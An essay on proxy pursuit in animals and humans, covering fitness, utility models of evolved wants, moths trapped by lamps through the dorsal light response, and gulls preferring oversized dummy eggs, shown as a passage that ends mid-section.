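# From supernormal stimuli to deliberate proxy pursuit in animals and humans

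## Proxies, fitness and the claim of a smooth gradient

Natural selection spreads heritable traits that lead their bearers to leave more descendants than their rivals do. But as far as anyone can tell, the resulting animals do not aim at leaving descendants. A moth circles a lamp, a gull tries to brood a wooden egg too big for any gull to have laid, a rat presses a lever for sweetened water, and a couple who want sex but no baby use contraception. Each behaviour responds to something that went along with reproduction in the conditions that shaped the species: the brightness of the sky, the size of an egg, sweetness, or sexual pleasure. A proxy is a cue or reward of this kind, which tracked reproductive success where the animal's lineage evolved but can fail to track it elsewhere.

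The cases seem to form a series, from the moth, which resembles a machine with a faulty input, to the couple, who know exactly what they are doing, with the gull and the rat somewhere in between. Gradualism is the claim that reflexive and deliberate proxy pursuit are two ends of one continuum. People can mean at least three things by this, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

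### Selection and fitness

Fitness is how successfully a genotype (a particular genetic make-up) or an individual leaves descendants, relative to others. Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, works through an example with peppered moths, whose dark form spread in sooty English cities because it was harder for birds to see. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring, fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. An allele (a version of a gene) for dark colour that raises survival to 1.33% has a fitness of 4. If the two types start out equally common, this difference is enough for the dark type to make up almost 90% of the population seven generations later.

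Counting an organism's offspring gives only a first approximation of its fitness, because chance affects the count. A well-camouflaged moth can drown in a puddle on its first night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, many philosophers of biology therefore treat an individual's fitness as a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The average number of offspring can mislead too. An organism that has two offspring every year and a rival that alternates between one and three both average two, but over each pair of years the first lineage grows fourfold (2 × 2) and the second only threefold (1 × 3).

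Relatives complicate the count further because they carry copies of the same genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* defines inclusive fitness as an individual's own reproductive output plus that of its kin, weighted by relatedness. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, an act that helps a relative but reduces the helper's own reproduction can evolve when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the relative's reproductive gain, *c* the helper's loss and *r* their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so an act that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring can spread if it gives a sister more than two extra.

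None of this makes fitness a target. In a dispute over whether human evolution predicts the results of AI training, Sotala imagines a keeper who likes pale moths. The keeper starts with a hundred moths in which 60% of the colour alleles are pale, and breeds from all the moths with two pale alleles, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark alleles. If every breeding moth passes on a hundred gametes, the pale allele has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the keeper's taste for pale moths favoured the pale allele over the dark one, but the keeper never had them in mind. Steven Kimbrough's *Concepts of fitness and selection* (1980) makes the point more generally by comparing four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness. It argues that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state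 the basic theory of evolution without the word. Philosophers still disagree about whether fitness is a cause or only a statistic, but neither view treats it as an aim that the animal has.

### Why selection builds wants for food and sex

In theory, animals could have evolved to want descendants and work out the rest for themselves. If descendants are what counts, such animals would seem hard to outcompete. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) built a model in *Information, evolution and utility* to find out when this is so.

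An agent meets a single option, such as food with a jealous rival nearby. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats the food and *q* if it walks away, so the best rule is to eat exactly when *p* − *q* > 0. The agent does not observe *p* and *q* directly. It gets a noisy signal of each and uses the same rule of thumb to turn both signals into estimates, whose difference is δ. Surviving to reproduce has a fixed utility of 1, but selection can adjust *y*, the utility of eating itself. The agent eats when *y* + δ > 0.

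If the agent processes its signals without error, the best *y* is zero, and it should care only about the final result. If its estimates are wrong, some other value of *y* will almost always do better. For example, if an animal is too quick to conclude after several years of plenty that famine is no longer a threat, it is better off simply liking food.

The argument depends on the assumption that the agent must use one rule for every signal. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic if taken literally, but defend it as a stand-in for the more plausible claim that no brain comes equipped with the right background statistics for every situation. Their examples are persuasive. Mutation can easily make some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and selection then favors the animals whose degree of liking works best. It is far harder for evolution to build in knowledge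 of vitamin A and its effects on the body, or the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time and that this figure varies with age and health.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University, described the same arrangement as a division of labour: a long evolutionary history has established that food is good, and the individual knows where the food is. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* describes a version of the problem in birds. A migrant has little time to choose a nest site and cannot directly observe how many chicks the site will support, so it goes by signs such as vegetation and the presence of other birds.

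The model also implies that a fully informed agent would do strictly better wanting only descendants. Yet people, who now know a good deal about vitamin A and conception, still have the wants that suited ancestors who lacked this knowledge.

### Executing adaptations

Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, because it implies that particular features of earlier environments lasted long enough for selection to work on them. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), two founders of evolutionary psychology, applied this point to behaviour in *The Past Explains the Present*. They argued that organisms execute the adaptations they have inherited rather than maximise fitness in whatever surroundings they meet. When their behaviour still serves fitness, it does so because the present resembles the past in the ways the adaptation depends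 on.

Their main example concerns incest. Children who grow up together from infancy tend not to be sexually interested in one another as adults, an effect named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck. For most of human history, the children around an infant were usually its kin, so early familiarity was a useful sign of kinship, and losing interest in familiar companions reduced inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim, however, raised unrelated children together in small, intimate groups. By Tooby and Cosmides's account, those children also grew up sexually uninterested in one another, although nothing made them unsuitable partners.

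Some biologists rejected this way of explaining behaviour. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, held that if widespread current behaviour has a biological explanation at all, it must lie in the behaviour's current contribution to inclusive fitness. A researcher who applied this approach to the kibbutz would look for a hidden benefit in avoiding one's nursery companions, and with enough ingenuity would always find one. Tooby and Cosmides trace the mistake to a resemblance between two feedback processes. Selection accumulates designs that promote fitness, and some minds contain mechanisms that steer towards a represented state of the world. This resemblance makes it easy to mistake the "goal" of the evolutionary process for the goal of the organism.

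"Executing" and "maximising" can both describe the same system. A chess program only ever executes instructions, yet it is sensible to say that it plays to win. The difference between the two descriptions lies in how the system behaves when its old means stop working. A chess program will drop a move it usually plays if the move loses in the current position, whereas the kibbutz children's aversion persisted even though their companions were unrelated to them. That is decent evidence against fitness as the goal in this case, but it does not rule out other goals. Tooby and Cosmides themselves accept that some psychological mechanisms seek goals, so their argument does not establish which animals pursue a proxy as a goal and which merely react to one.

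### Proxies that estimate and proxies that animals want

The word "proxy" can refer to two things. It can be a cue that an animal uses to estimate some state of the world, as in "bright means up", or something that the animal seeks in its own right, as in "sweet is good".

A proxy that an animal uses as a cue fails differently from one that it wants. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light that its surface reflects. Some roads and buildings polarise light more strongly than streams do, and *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes insects laying eggs on them, where the eggs die. This is an evolutionary trap, a situation in which a once reliable cue now leads an animal to a harmful choice. An insect that could tell asphalt from water would escape the trap without any change in what it wants. Better information has much less effect when the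 animal wants the proxy itself. Someone who learns that a sweetener contains no energy can still enjoy its sweetness.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) illustrates the same contrast in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations* with a list. The contents of a shopping bag should match the list if it directs the shopping, but the list should match the contents if it describes what is in the bag. Millikan proposes that some representations do both jobs and are more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. The cockroach's escape response is a good candidate. When hairs on a pair of appendages at the tip of its abdomen detect a gust of air, the cockroach runs, and there is no further answer to whether the gust means "a toad is striking" or "run". If Millikan is right, the simplest cases of proxy pursuit come before the division into estimates and wants.

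Sweetness is another kind of mixed case. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, notes that non-nutritive sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugar. The eater therefore gets a false signal about the food but also enjoys the taste. Careless description can also blur the distinction. In a footnote, Samuelson and Swinkels credit moths with a utility for "flying toward the light", which assumes that moths seek light. Moths might instead be using light to tell which way is up, and their crowding round a lamp doesn't show which explanation is right.

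### Three readings of gradualism

In its mildest form, gradualism is the claim that the capacities involved vary by small degrees. The philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of how belief evolved, which Spurrett (2015) sets out and criticises in *The Natural History of Desire*, offers a possible series of this kind, in which every step could be small. The series starts with a detection system, which ties one cue to one response, like the cockroach's. Other animals can exploit such a system by faking the cue, as predators do when they copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates and eat the ones that come. An animal can do better by combining cues. Reed warblers, in whose nests cuckoos lay eggs, weigh an egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal can also have several possible responses to the same situation, such as fleeing from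 a predator, approaching it or just keeping watch. With both improvements, an internal state can track something in the world without being tied to any particular act. Sterelny calls such states belief-like.

A stronger reading is that all the cases share one mechanism that has only grown, so the couple with the contraceptives have what the moth has, plus more memory and more cues. Similar failures are weak evidence for this. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John et al., 2023) gives a single general account of proxy failure in brains, ecology and economics. That breadth is a reason for caution, since a dopamine system and a performance target share no parts.

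Sterelny doubts that even belief and desire have parallel evolutionary histories. The outside world is full of camouflage and mimicry, so selection favors elaborate ways of tracking it. But the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so signals of need should be honest, and a drive such as thirst can mostly guide behavior without a represented goal. Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to read. Salt receptors, for instance, respond to sodium already in the body as well as sodium in food, and an animal must weigh thirst against the predator at the waterhole. That seems right, and it explains why selection would favor more elaborate desires as well as beliefs, but it does not show that the elaboration always used the same mechanisms.

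On the remaining, historical reading, the stages arose in order within lineages, with reflex first and deliberation last. Comparing living species cannot establish that order, because living moths are not the ancestors of the other animals in the comparison. Spurrett leaves open whether preferences, meaning internal states that represent how much an option is worth, evolved once, like hearts, or many times, like eyes. He also thinks some insects plausibly have preferences, which makes it harder to treat insects as the lowest stage.

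### The rival view

The opposing view is that the cases change in kind somewhere along the row. Millikan (1997), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, distinguishes two broad kinds of purposive behaviour, and behaviour can have a biological purpose without the animal having anything in mind. On one version of the view, the break comes when an animal represents a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's distinction between habit-based and intentional agents fits this version, since an intentional agent is sensitive to what its act produces and to how much that result is worth. Another version puts the break later, at deliberate proxy pursuit, where the agent seeks the proxy as a goal and knows that the proxy differs from what it once stood for. A rat might well meet the first condition without coming close to the second.

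Intermediate forms alone do not refute either version, because small steps can lead to something new. Gradualists need cases in which an animal partly represents a goal or partly grasps the gap. Spurrett suggests a possible case, a creature that has finely ranked preferences over foods but switches between foraging and other activities without relying on preferences. If such creatures exist, any break falls between behaviours of the same animal, so it makes more sense to classify behaviours than species.

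Four questions, put to each case in turn, bring the dispute down to things that an experiment or an observation can reach.

1. What does the animal respond to? The obvious answer is often a guess, and finding the real cue takes experiments that separate it from everything that normally accompanies it, as polarised light normally accompanies water.

2. Can it learn from the failure? A fixed response and a learned one may look identical on the first occasion. Opportunity matters as well as ability: *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal a single chance to respond in its whole life, so its failure to improve says nothing about how clever it is.

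3. Does it represent the proxy as a goal? Persistence is poor evidence, since a reflex can persist too. The laboratory test is to make the reward worthless to the animal and see whether it goes on working for it.

4. Does it know about the gap, and does knowing change what it does? The philosopher Daniel Dennett's ladder of creatures, which ranks them by how they learn and think, is one attempt to say what such knowledge requires. Knowledge need not pull behaviour back towards fitness, or even away from the proxy. People buy diet drinks because they know that the sweetness comes without the sugar.

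## Moths and artificial light

For a long time nobody could say what a moth at a lamp responds to, because the available cameras could not follow a small insect's flight in three dimensions in the dark. People have trapped insects with lamps since Roman times, and one researcher even attached moths to polystyrene boats, but there was little data on how free insects fly near a light.

### Older explanations

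The best-known explanation is that moths mistake the lamp for the moon. The moon is so far away that an insect which keeps it at a fixed angle flies in a straight line. A lamp is close, so its direction changes as the insect flies past, and the insect has to keep turning to hold the angle. If the angle is less than 90°, the path is a logarithmic spiral towards the lamp. For example, a moth that holds the lamp 80° to the left of its heading ends each lap a third as far from the lamp as it began. The theory therefore predicts that moths spiral inwards and that each moth keeps the lamp on the same side of its body.

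If moths instead treat the lamp as a way out, like a gap in the foliage, they should fly straight at it. If its heat attracts them, a lamp that gives off almost no infrared should attract few moths. If the light blinds their night-adapted eyes, they should blunder around near it in no consistent pattern. Owens and Lewis reviewed most of these ideas in *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects* (2018) and noted that how much they explain varies by species. Some insects spiral round a lamp, some approach it directly, and some perch on or under it as if stunned.

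### Backs turned to the lamp

For *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024), Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with two high-speed cameras and infrared lighting, which the insects presumably could not see. Their 477 videos cover ten insect orders, though most show moths or butterflies. Three unusual flight patterns kept appearing. Insects that *orbited* flew round the lamp at a steady speed, banked so that their backs faced it. Insects that *stalled* flew away from the lamp, climbing more and more steeply until they stopped making progress. Insects that *inverted* flew directly over the lamp, flipped upside down and dived towards the ground. Many righted themselves once they were below the lamp, then climbed above it and flipped again.

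How often each pattern appeared depended on where the light was. The table gives the number of videos in which Fabian and colleagues saw each pattern, and a single video can show more than one.

| Lighting | Videos | Orbiting | Stalling | Inverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultraviolet bulb, facing down | 125 | 96 | 82 | 83 |
| Ultraviolet bulb, facing up | 83 | 16 | 38 | 44 |
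| Ultraviolet tube, hung vertically | 127 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| Lit white sheet on the ground | 46 | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Lit white sheet overhead | 55 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The comparison between the two sheets is the most informative, because the same kind of ultraviolet tube lit both. Above the sheet on the ground, insects turned over and crashed in almost every video. Under the overhead sheet, which glowed evenly like a sky, most flew normally. They did not fly up to the tube or cluster around it.

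Fabian and colleagues explain all this by the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps a flying insect's back towards the brightest part of its surroundings. Throughout the history of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest part, even at night, so the reflex kept insects the right way up. They need a cue like this because gravity is hard to sense in flight. The pull on an insect's dangling legs may indicate which way is down while it hovers, but much less so during fast manoeuvres. Most of its other sense organs measure how quickly its body is rotating, not which way up it is.

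Near a lamp, the reflex turns the insect's back to the light. Since the wings push the insect roughly in the direction its back faces, the tilt pulls it sideways and bends its path into a circle. If the insect is flying away from the lamp, the light is behind it, so it pitches upwards and stalls. If it is above the lamp, it rolls upside down.

To measure the tilt, the team glued tiny frames with reflective markers to insects' backs and flew them in a tent two metres across. They tested yellow underwing moths, Lorquin's atlas moths and two species of dragonfly that fly by day and don't normally gather at lamps. In 538 flights, all the insects flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the light. They averaged between 0.79 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that the back tilts directly towards the lamp and −1 directly away from it. One of the dragonflies scored 0.17 in the dark. The yellow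 underwings typically banked at 14° under a diffuse ceiling light and at 48° near a lamp.

### Modelling the steering

Fabian and colleagues then built a simulation to find out whether the reflex alone could produce these paths. The simulated insect always pushes itself in the same direction relative to its own body, forwards and towards its back, so it can steer only by rotating. At each moment it rotates by the sum of three corrections:

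*k*₁θ + *k*₂γ + *k*₃β

Here θ is the angle between the direction the insect's back faces and the line to the lamp, so the first term turns the insect's back to the light. The angle γ is between the direction its back faces and true vertical, so the second term rights the insect. This term represents whatever helps the insect stay upright without light, and the team included it because the dragonflies kept some of their balance in total darkness. The angle β is between the long axis of the body and the direction of travel, so the third term keeps the insect facing the way it is going. Each *k* sets how fast a correction works. If *k*₁ is 15 per second, an error of 10° makes the insect turn at 150° per second.

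With *k*₁ and *k*₃ at 15 and *k*₂ at 1, the same simulated insect orbited, stalled or inverted depending only on where it started. These settings also give a rough size for an orbit. The insect accelerates itself at 15 m/s² towards its back and 5 m/s² forwards. To hold its height, it must bank at about 49°, so that the vertical part of the 15 m/s² cancels gravity (9.8 m/s²). The horizontal part, about 11 m/s², pulls it sideways. Its forward push balances drag at about 2.5 m/s, and at that speed the sideways pull produces a circle a little over half a metre in radius.

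To check that the result did not depend on one set of values, the team also ran 300 five-second simulations with random starting points and random values for most of the settings. In the last three seconds, the median rate of change in distance from the lamp was −0.06 m/s, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the light term removed, the median insect flew away at 1.85 m/s. So the reflex is enough to trap an insect, although a simulation cannot rule out that real insects have other reasons to stay.

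The same program can simulate a moon compass by having each insect keep the lamp at its starting angle. Some of these simulated insects spiralled in, but without the consistent right-angled flight of real insects. Fabian and colleagues also report that the simulated insects escaped from the light at a median of −1.75 m/s, which is hard to interpret because a negative number in their other simulations means that the insect got closer.

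A field test gives better evidence against the compass explanation. The team hung two ultraviolet lamps outdoors, waited until an insect was circling under one, and then switched to the other. An insect that uses the lamp as a compass should keep the new lamp on the same side of its body and so keep circling in the same direction. In 37 videos the insect orbited the new lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed direction. Twenty of the 37 videos showed day-flying butterflies of the family Pieridae, which are not typical of the insects drawn to lamps, but noctuid moths reversed in 9 of 12 videos. In three other videos the insect changed direction around a single lamp without a switch of lamps.

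The remaining theories also conflict with the evidence. Heat cannot be the attraction, because LEDs give off almost no infrared and still trap vast numbers of insects. If the light blinded insects, their flight patterns would not be so regular, and if they were heading for it as an exit, they would not fly at right angles to it.

### What the reflex does not explain

Some insects are unaffected by artificial light, at least some of the time. In the tent, three oleander hawkmoths flew straight over upward-facing bulbs without tilting or circling. Yet Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night* notes that people often catch this species in light traps outdoors. In the same article, Fabian suggests that certain species can suppress or strengthen the response depending on circumstances. Science News Explores' *Which way is up?* reports another suggestion, that insects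 might learn over time to avoid artificial light. Learning seems unlikely to explain the hawkmoths' behavior in the tent, because the team had reared them from purchased pupae, giving them little chance to learn about lamps.

Vinegar flies, the small fruit flies common in laboratories, also flew normally over a lamp. *Flight in the dark* (Maya, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) offers part of a possible explanation. When the researchers switched off the light while insects were flying, honeybees crashed all 217 times, starting to fall after about a tenth of a second. Fruit flies and mosquitoes slowed down, changed course and kept flying for at least the quarter of a second that the cameras recorded. Unlike bees, flies and mosquitoes have halteres, small gyroscopic organs that sense rotation. But halteres cannot be the whole explanation, because several other kinds of fly tested by Fabian and colleagues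 also have them, and those flies tipped over and crashed when ultraviolet light came from below. They did not crash over white light, so colour matters too.

The theory that replaced the moon compass has a more basic problem. A reflex that turns an insect's back to the brightest thing in view should tilt it towards a low moon, and Fabian and colleagues say they do not know why this doesn't happen. They suggest that insects' eyes may adjust to bright patches in a natural scene, but no one has tested this yet.

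The theory is also limited to short distances. The field cameras covered a space no more than two metres across, so they could show why insects stay at a lamp but not how they get there. *Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* (2021) cites an earlier estimate that sodium streetlights attract moths from more than 20 metres away. Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, tested longer distances by fitting moths with tiny radar transponders. According to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024), they tracked 95 moths from a release point surrounded by six streetlights 85 metres away. They expected most of the moths to fly to a light, but only 4% did.

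The low figure fits the idea that lamps mostly trap insects that happen to pass close by. But the streetlights also affected moths that never reached them. Degen and colleagues found that the flights of hawkmoths and lappet moths became more winding, and that the lights acted as a barrier to lappet moths when the moon was not available as a cue. A reflex for staying upright does not obviously explain why the moon matters. The compass theory may still be right that lamps interfere with navigation, even if it is wrong about circling.

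Later work also suggests that artificial light has several effects. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025, *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth*) tethered fall armyworm moths in a cylinder from which they could see only the sky. The 25 moths tested outdoors tended to head for the darker part of the sky, away from the glow of towns, although in autumn they should have been heading south. Briolat, Galloway and colleagues (2026, *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths*) kept 843 moths of 23 species in chambers overnight and found that white LEDs at streetlight strength cut their activity by 85% on average. Some moths that people find at a lamp in the morning may therefore have simply stopped moving after landing.

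*Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) reports the result that least fits the idea of a reflex for staying upright. In indoor tests of this one moth species, 45 of 133 males flew directly towards the lamp, compared with one of 121 females that were not laying eggs. The escape theory predicts direct flight, and a reflex for staying upright should not differ so much between the sexes. The counts do not include body angles, so they do not establish what the males were doing on the way, but they are a good reason not to extend one explanation to every moth. Reinhard, Dietenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy*, still call flight to light a riddle that may have different answers in different species.

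### A false sense of "up"

For the circling insects, though, there is strong evidence that they misjudge which way is up and are not trying to get anything from the lamp. If they were seeking light, they should have flown up to the glowing sheet overhead, but they flew along beneath it. Moving the light to where the sky should be was enough to restore normal flight, much as an insect that could tell asphalt from water would stop laying eggs on roads.

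The lamp also differs from a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response, because it traps the insect largely by its position. Most of the filmed insects did not fly towards the light, contrary to the economists' passing remark that moths have a utility for "flying toward the light".

Both the moth and the egg-laying insect are in an evolutionary trap. Tüzün, De Meester and Hölker (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night*, describe traits that evolved under dark nights as potential evolutionary traps. In Michigan Public's *'Like moths to a flame'?* (2024), Fabian says the reflex "works beautifully until somebody invents the lamp". The moth is only trying to stay level, so it makes a bad choice only in a loose sense, although biologists usually describe trapped animals this way. We can infer from a trap that a cue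 has failed, but not whether the animal was pursuing anything.

The moth's response to lamps is therefore a poor starting point for a series meant to lead to deliberate pursuit. A gradualist can still start with reflexes, but adding cues and memory to this one would produce a better sense of balance without creating a liking for lamps at any stage. Moths may well pursue other things, such as mates, and those pursuits would be better places to look for a simple form of wanting.

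### Correction by selection

These experiments don't show any moth learning to escape the trap, but a population can change even if no individual does. In this respect the moth resembles what Dennett calls a Darwinian creature, whose responses change only through selection. Lamps kill moths and keep them from feeding and mating, so moths less prone to fly to lamps should leave more offspring where lights are common.

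Altermatt and Ebert (2016), in *Reduced flight-to-light behaviour of moth populations exposed to long-term urban light pollution*, tested whether spindle ermine moths, a small white species, fly to light less if they come from brightly lit towns than if they come from dark countryside. They collected young caterpillars from both habitats and reared them under the same conditions. Two or three days after the adults emerged, the researchers released them at one end of a large cage with a light trap at the other, and counted the trapped moths eight hours later. The urban moths' flight to light was 30% weaker. The University of Basel's *City Moths Avoid the Light* (2016) announced that urban moths had "learned to avoid light", but the adults in the experiment had grown up in a laboratory and had never flown near a streetlight.

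Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, later measured 680 of the same specimens, kept frozen since the experiment. Urban males had wings 3.9% smaller in area than rural males, and urban females had wings 2% narrower than rural females. Females with smaller wings were less likely to have flown to the light, and males showed the same but weaker tendency. This suggests that urban moths may fly less. If so, selection has reduced how often moths are harmed by their faulty sense of "up" without correcting that sense. Flying less would probably also make it harder for them to find food and colonise new places.

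However, the wing differences look small compared with a 30% change in behaviour, and the team could not measure the moths' eyes, which may also have changed. Lighting may not be the main cause of the smaller wings, because the spindle trees that the caterpillars eat may be scattered in towns, and moths that leave an isolated patch of food can do worse than those that stay.

The difference also may not be inherited. Tüzün and colleagues note that the caterpillars began life in the wild, so early experience or their mothers' condition could have affected them. Few studies have avoided this problem by breeding animals for several generations before testing them. Two that did, on a cricket and on the latticed heath moth, found no sign of adaptation to night lighting, while a third found that urban fruit flies of one species coped with it better than rural ones. None of the three measured flight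 to light, so they neither confirm nor contradict the ermine moth result. Breeding ermine moths in the laboratory for two generations and then repeating the cage test would show how much of the difference is genetic.

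## Birds that prefer oversized eggs

Gulls, geese and many other ground-nesting birds will retrieve an egg that has rolled out of the nest. The bird stretches its neck over the egg and draws it in with the underside of its bill. Researchers can test which of two eggs a bird prefers by placing both on the rim of the nest and seeing which it retrieves first. Some birds prefer artificial eggs that are bigger, or more boldly marked, than any their species lays.

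An egg like this is a supernormal stimulus because it draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. Much of the early evidence comes from Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on animal behaviour. His theory of instinct allows for supernormal stimuli, but researchers can find out which ones exist only by experiment.

### Sign stimuli

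Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an unlearned response depends on only a few of the features an animal senses in a situation. He called these sign stimuli. A male stickleback with a territory attacks a crude model fish with a red underside much more than a lifelike model without the red. A robin attacks a bundle of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin, which has a brown breast.

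An animal that ignores a feature may still be able to see it. Grayling butterflies strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers, but males chase paper butterflies of every colour equally readily, which is why Tinbergen long thought the species was colour-blind. He concluded from this difference that each response has its own "innate releasing mechanism", a part of the nervous system that sets off the response when the right sign stimuli arrive. A female stickleback follows a male to his nest because he is red. She then lays her eggs because he prods her near the tail, and prodding her with a glass rod works just as well. So she doesn't need a single representation of "male" to complete courtship.

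The effects of sign stimuli also add up. A male grayling butterfly chases a model more readily if it is dark, if it flutters and if it is close. A pale model that glides past draws few chases, and painting it dark increases them about as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen compared this to a reservoir that collects contributions from all the stimuli, where the strength of the response depends only on the level. The animal's internal motivation also adds to that level.

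Suppose a female stickleback responds to a male when her motivation and his signals add up to at least 10 (the numbers are invented). If her motivation supplies 5, his zigzag dance 4 and his red belly 3, the total is 12 and she responds. Without the red, the total is 9 and she doesn't. A more motivated female, who supplies 7, reaches 11 without the red. This is why Tinbergen rejected another biologist's claim that the red belly has no function. Females in that biologist's study had accepted males under red light, which hides the colour, but this shows only that the other contributions were enough.

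The same object can also trigger conflicting responses. Herring gulls peck at red objects in the nest and throw them out, though Tinbergen could not explain why. When he gave a gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape but painted bright red, the bird kept starting to sit in response to the shape, then breaking off to peck at the colour. If it managed to sit, it settled, because it could now feel the egg but not see it.

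Under the adding rule, a feature can contribute more than it does in the natural object. If a bigger egg adds more to the total, a bird could prefer an egg larger than any real one. But a larger feature is not always more effective. Young thrushes gape towards a parent's head, which they pick out partly by its size relative to the body. When Tinbergen and a colleague put two "heads" on a cardboard body 4 cm across, the nestlings favoured the 1 cm head over the 3 cm one, but on an 8 cm body they favoured the larger head.

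The reservoir model has not held up well. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) recounts that critics attacked the assumption of innateness and found the model physiologically implausible, and that Tinbergen largely conceded. However, the experiments on individual features do not depend on the model.

### Wooden eggs at Wassenaar

Tinbergen's egg tests began in a herring gull colony in the Dutch dunes, with a female that had laid blue eggs for years. In *Nieuwe feiten over de sociologie van de zilvermeeuwen*, Booy and Tinbergen (1937) tested whether she and her mate preferred their own blue eggs or a neighbour's ordinary brown ones. They made two artificial nests beside the real one, put a clutch in each, and watched from a hide. Neither bird seemed to prefer either colour. The male crouched or sat on the brown eggs 12 times and on the blue eggs 12 times, and the female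 chose brown 10 times and blue 7 times.

To test stronger colours they needed wooden eggs, which they painted and offered to the gulls as two clutches that differed only in colour. Gulls sat on blue and yellow eggs as readily as on normal ones, but less often on red. They sat on plain grey eggs as readily as on speckled ones. The two researchers had only just begun testing shape, and had not yet tested size. The first gull to receive three sharp-edged wooden blocks in normal egg colours sat on them and left the normal eggs next to it.

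Tinbergen's 1948 paper cites this article for the claim that shape matters to a brooding gull and colour hardly does. But the article's only shape test, on a single bird, suggests the opposite. Later work did find that shape matters, so the claim was roughly right.

### The plover and the oystercatcher

Other species gave the first clear evidence of a preference for something unnatural. In 1937 the zoologists Koehler and Zagarus reported that ringed plovers, whose eggs have dark brown spots on a light brown ground, preferred artificial eggs with black spots on white, which had the same kind of pattern with more contrast.

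Tinbergen described the best-known case in his book *The Study of Instinct* (1951). He offered oystercatchers a choice between an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and a giant egg twice as long as the gull's and about eight times its volume. They usually chose the giant egg. An oystercatcher also preferred a clutch of five eggs to its usual three. These results show that the preference can extend well beyond the natural range, but they don't show how much of it is due to size alone or how size compares with colour and markings.

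### The Groningen gull experiments

Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen, spent much of his career on that problem. According to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999), the group led by Baerends and Rudolf Drent at the University of Groningen studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about 200 dummy eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, that Baerends and his students took to a colony on the island of Terschelling.

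The Groningen group mostly measured which of two dummy eggs a gull fetched first. In the simplest tests, the dummies differed in only one feature, such as size. Tinbergen had warned that choice tests can mislead, because an animal often responds to whichever object it sees first. The group gave each gull a sequence of tests rather than repeating one standard test on many birds, and called this "playing chess with the gulls". They never described their procedure clearly enough for others to repeat it easily, and some of their decisions look arbitrary.

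Baerends and Drent published the results in 1982. Among dummies from half to twice the length of a normal egg, the larger a dummy was, the more likely a gull was to fetch it. The gulls also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, which Baerends and Drent attributed to fear of the largest dummies. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* also reports that very large dummy eggshells frightened the birds and interfered with their habit of clearing broken shells from the nest.

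Shape had a surprisingly small effect. Gulls slightly preferred normally shaped dummies to ones that were too long or too broad. They liked cylinders and prisms even less, but still fetched and sat on them.

The gulls liked green best, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown is the most common background colour of their own eggs. They also preferred dark speckles on a light background, and many small speckles to a few large ones. A large egg can make up for a less preferred colour, but the university's own report that gulls don't care about colour and hardly notice the dots is misleading.

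Researchers can use this kind of compensation to test whether the features' effects add up. If they do, the extra size needed to make up for brown instead of green should be about the same on a speckled egg as on a plain one. When the group varied size, shape, colour and speckling together, the results suggested that each contributed independently. The birds clearly preferred a model egg to real ones when it had normal proportions, was 50% larger, and was green with dense dark speckles.

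The dummies that the group made to imitate normal eggs did not work as well as real eggs, so the gulls must have been using some feature that the painted wooden dummies lacked. The big green egg's success is more impressive because it lacked this feature too, but the result also means that the list of features is incomplete.

### Volleyballs and abandoned clutches

In popular retellings, the oystercatcher climbs onto a volleyball while its own eggs go cold. One such retelling, Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball*, adds that the eggs can survive only if someone takes the ball away.

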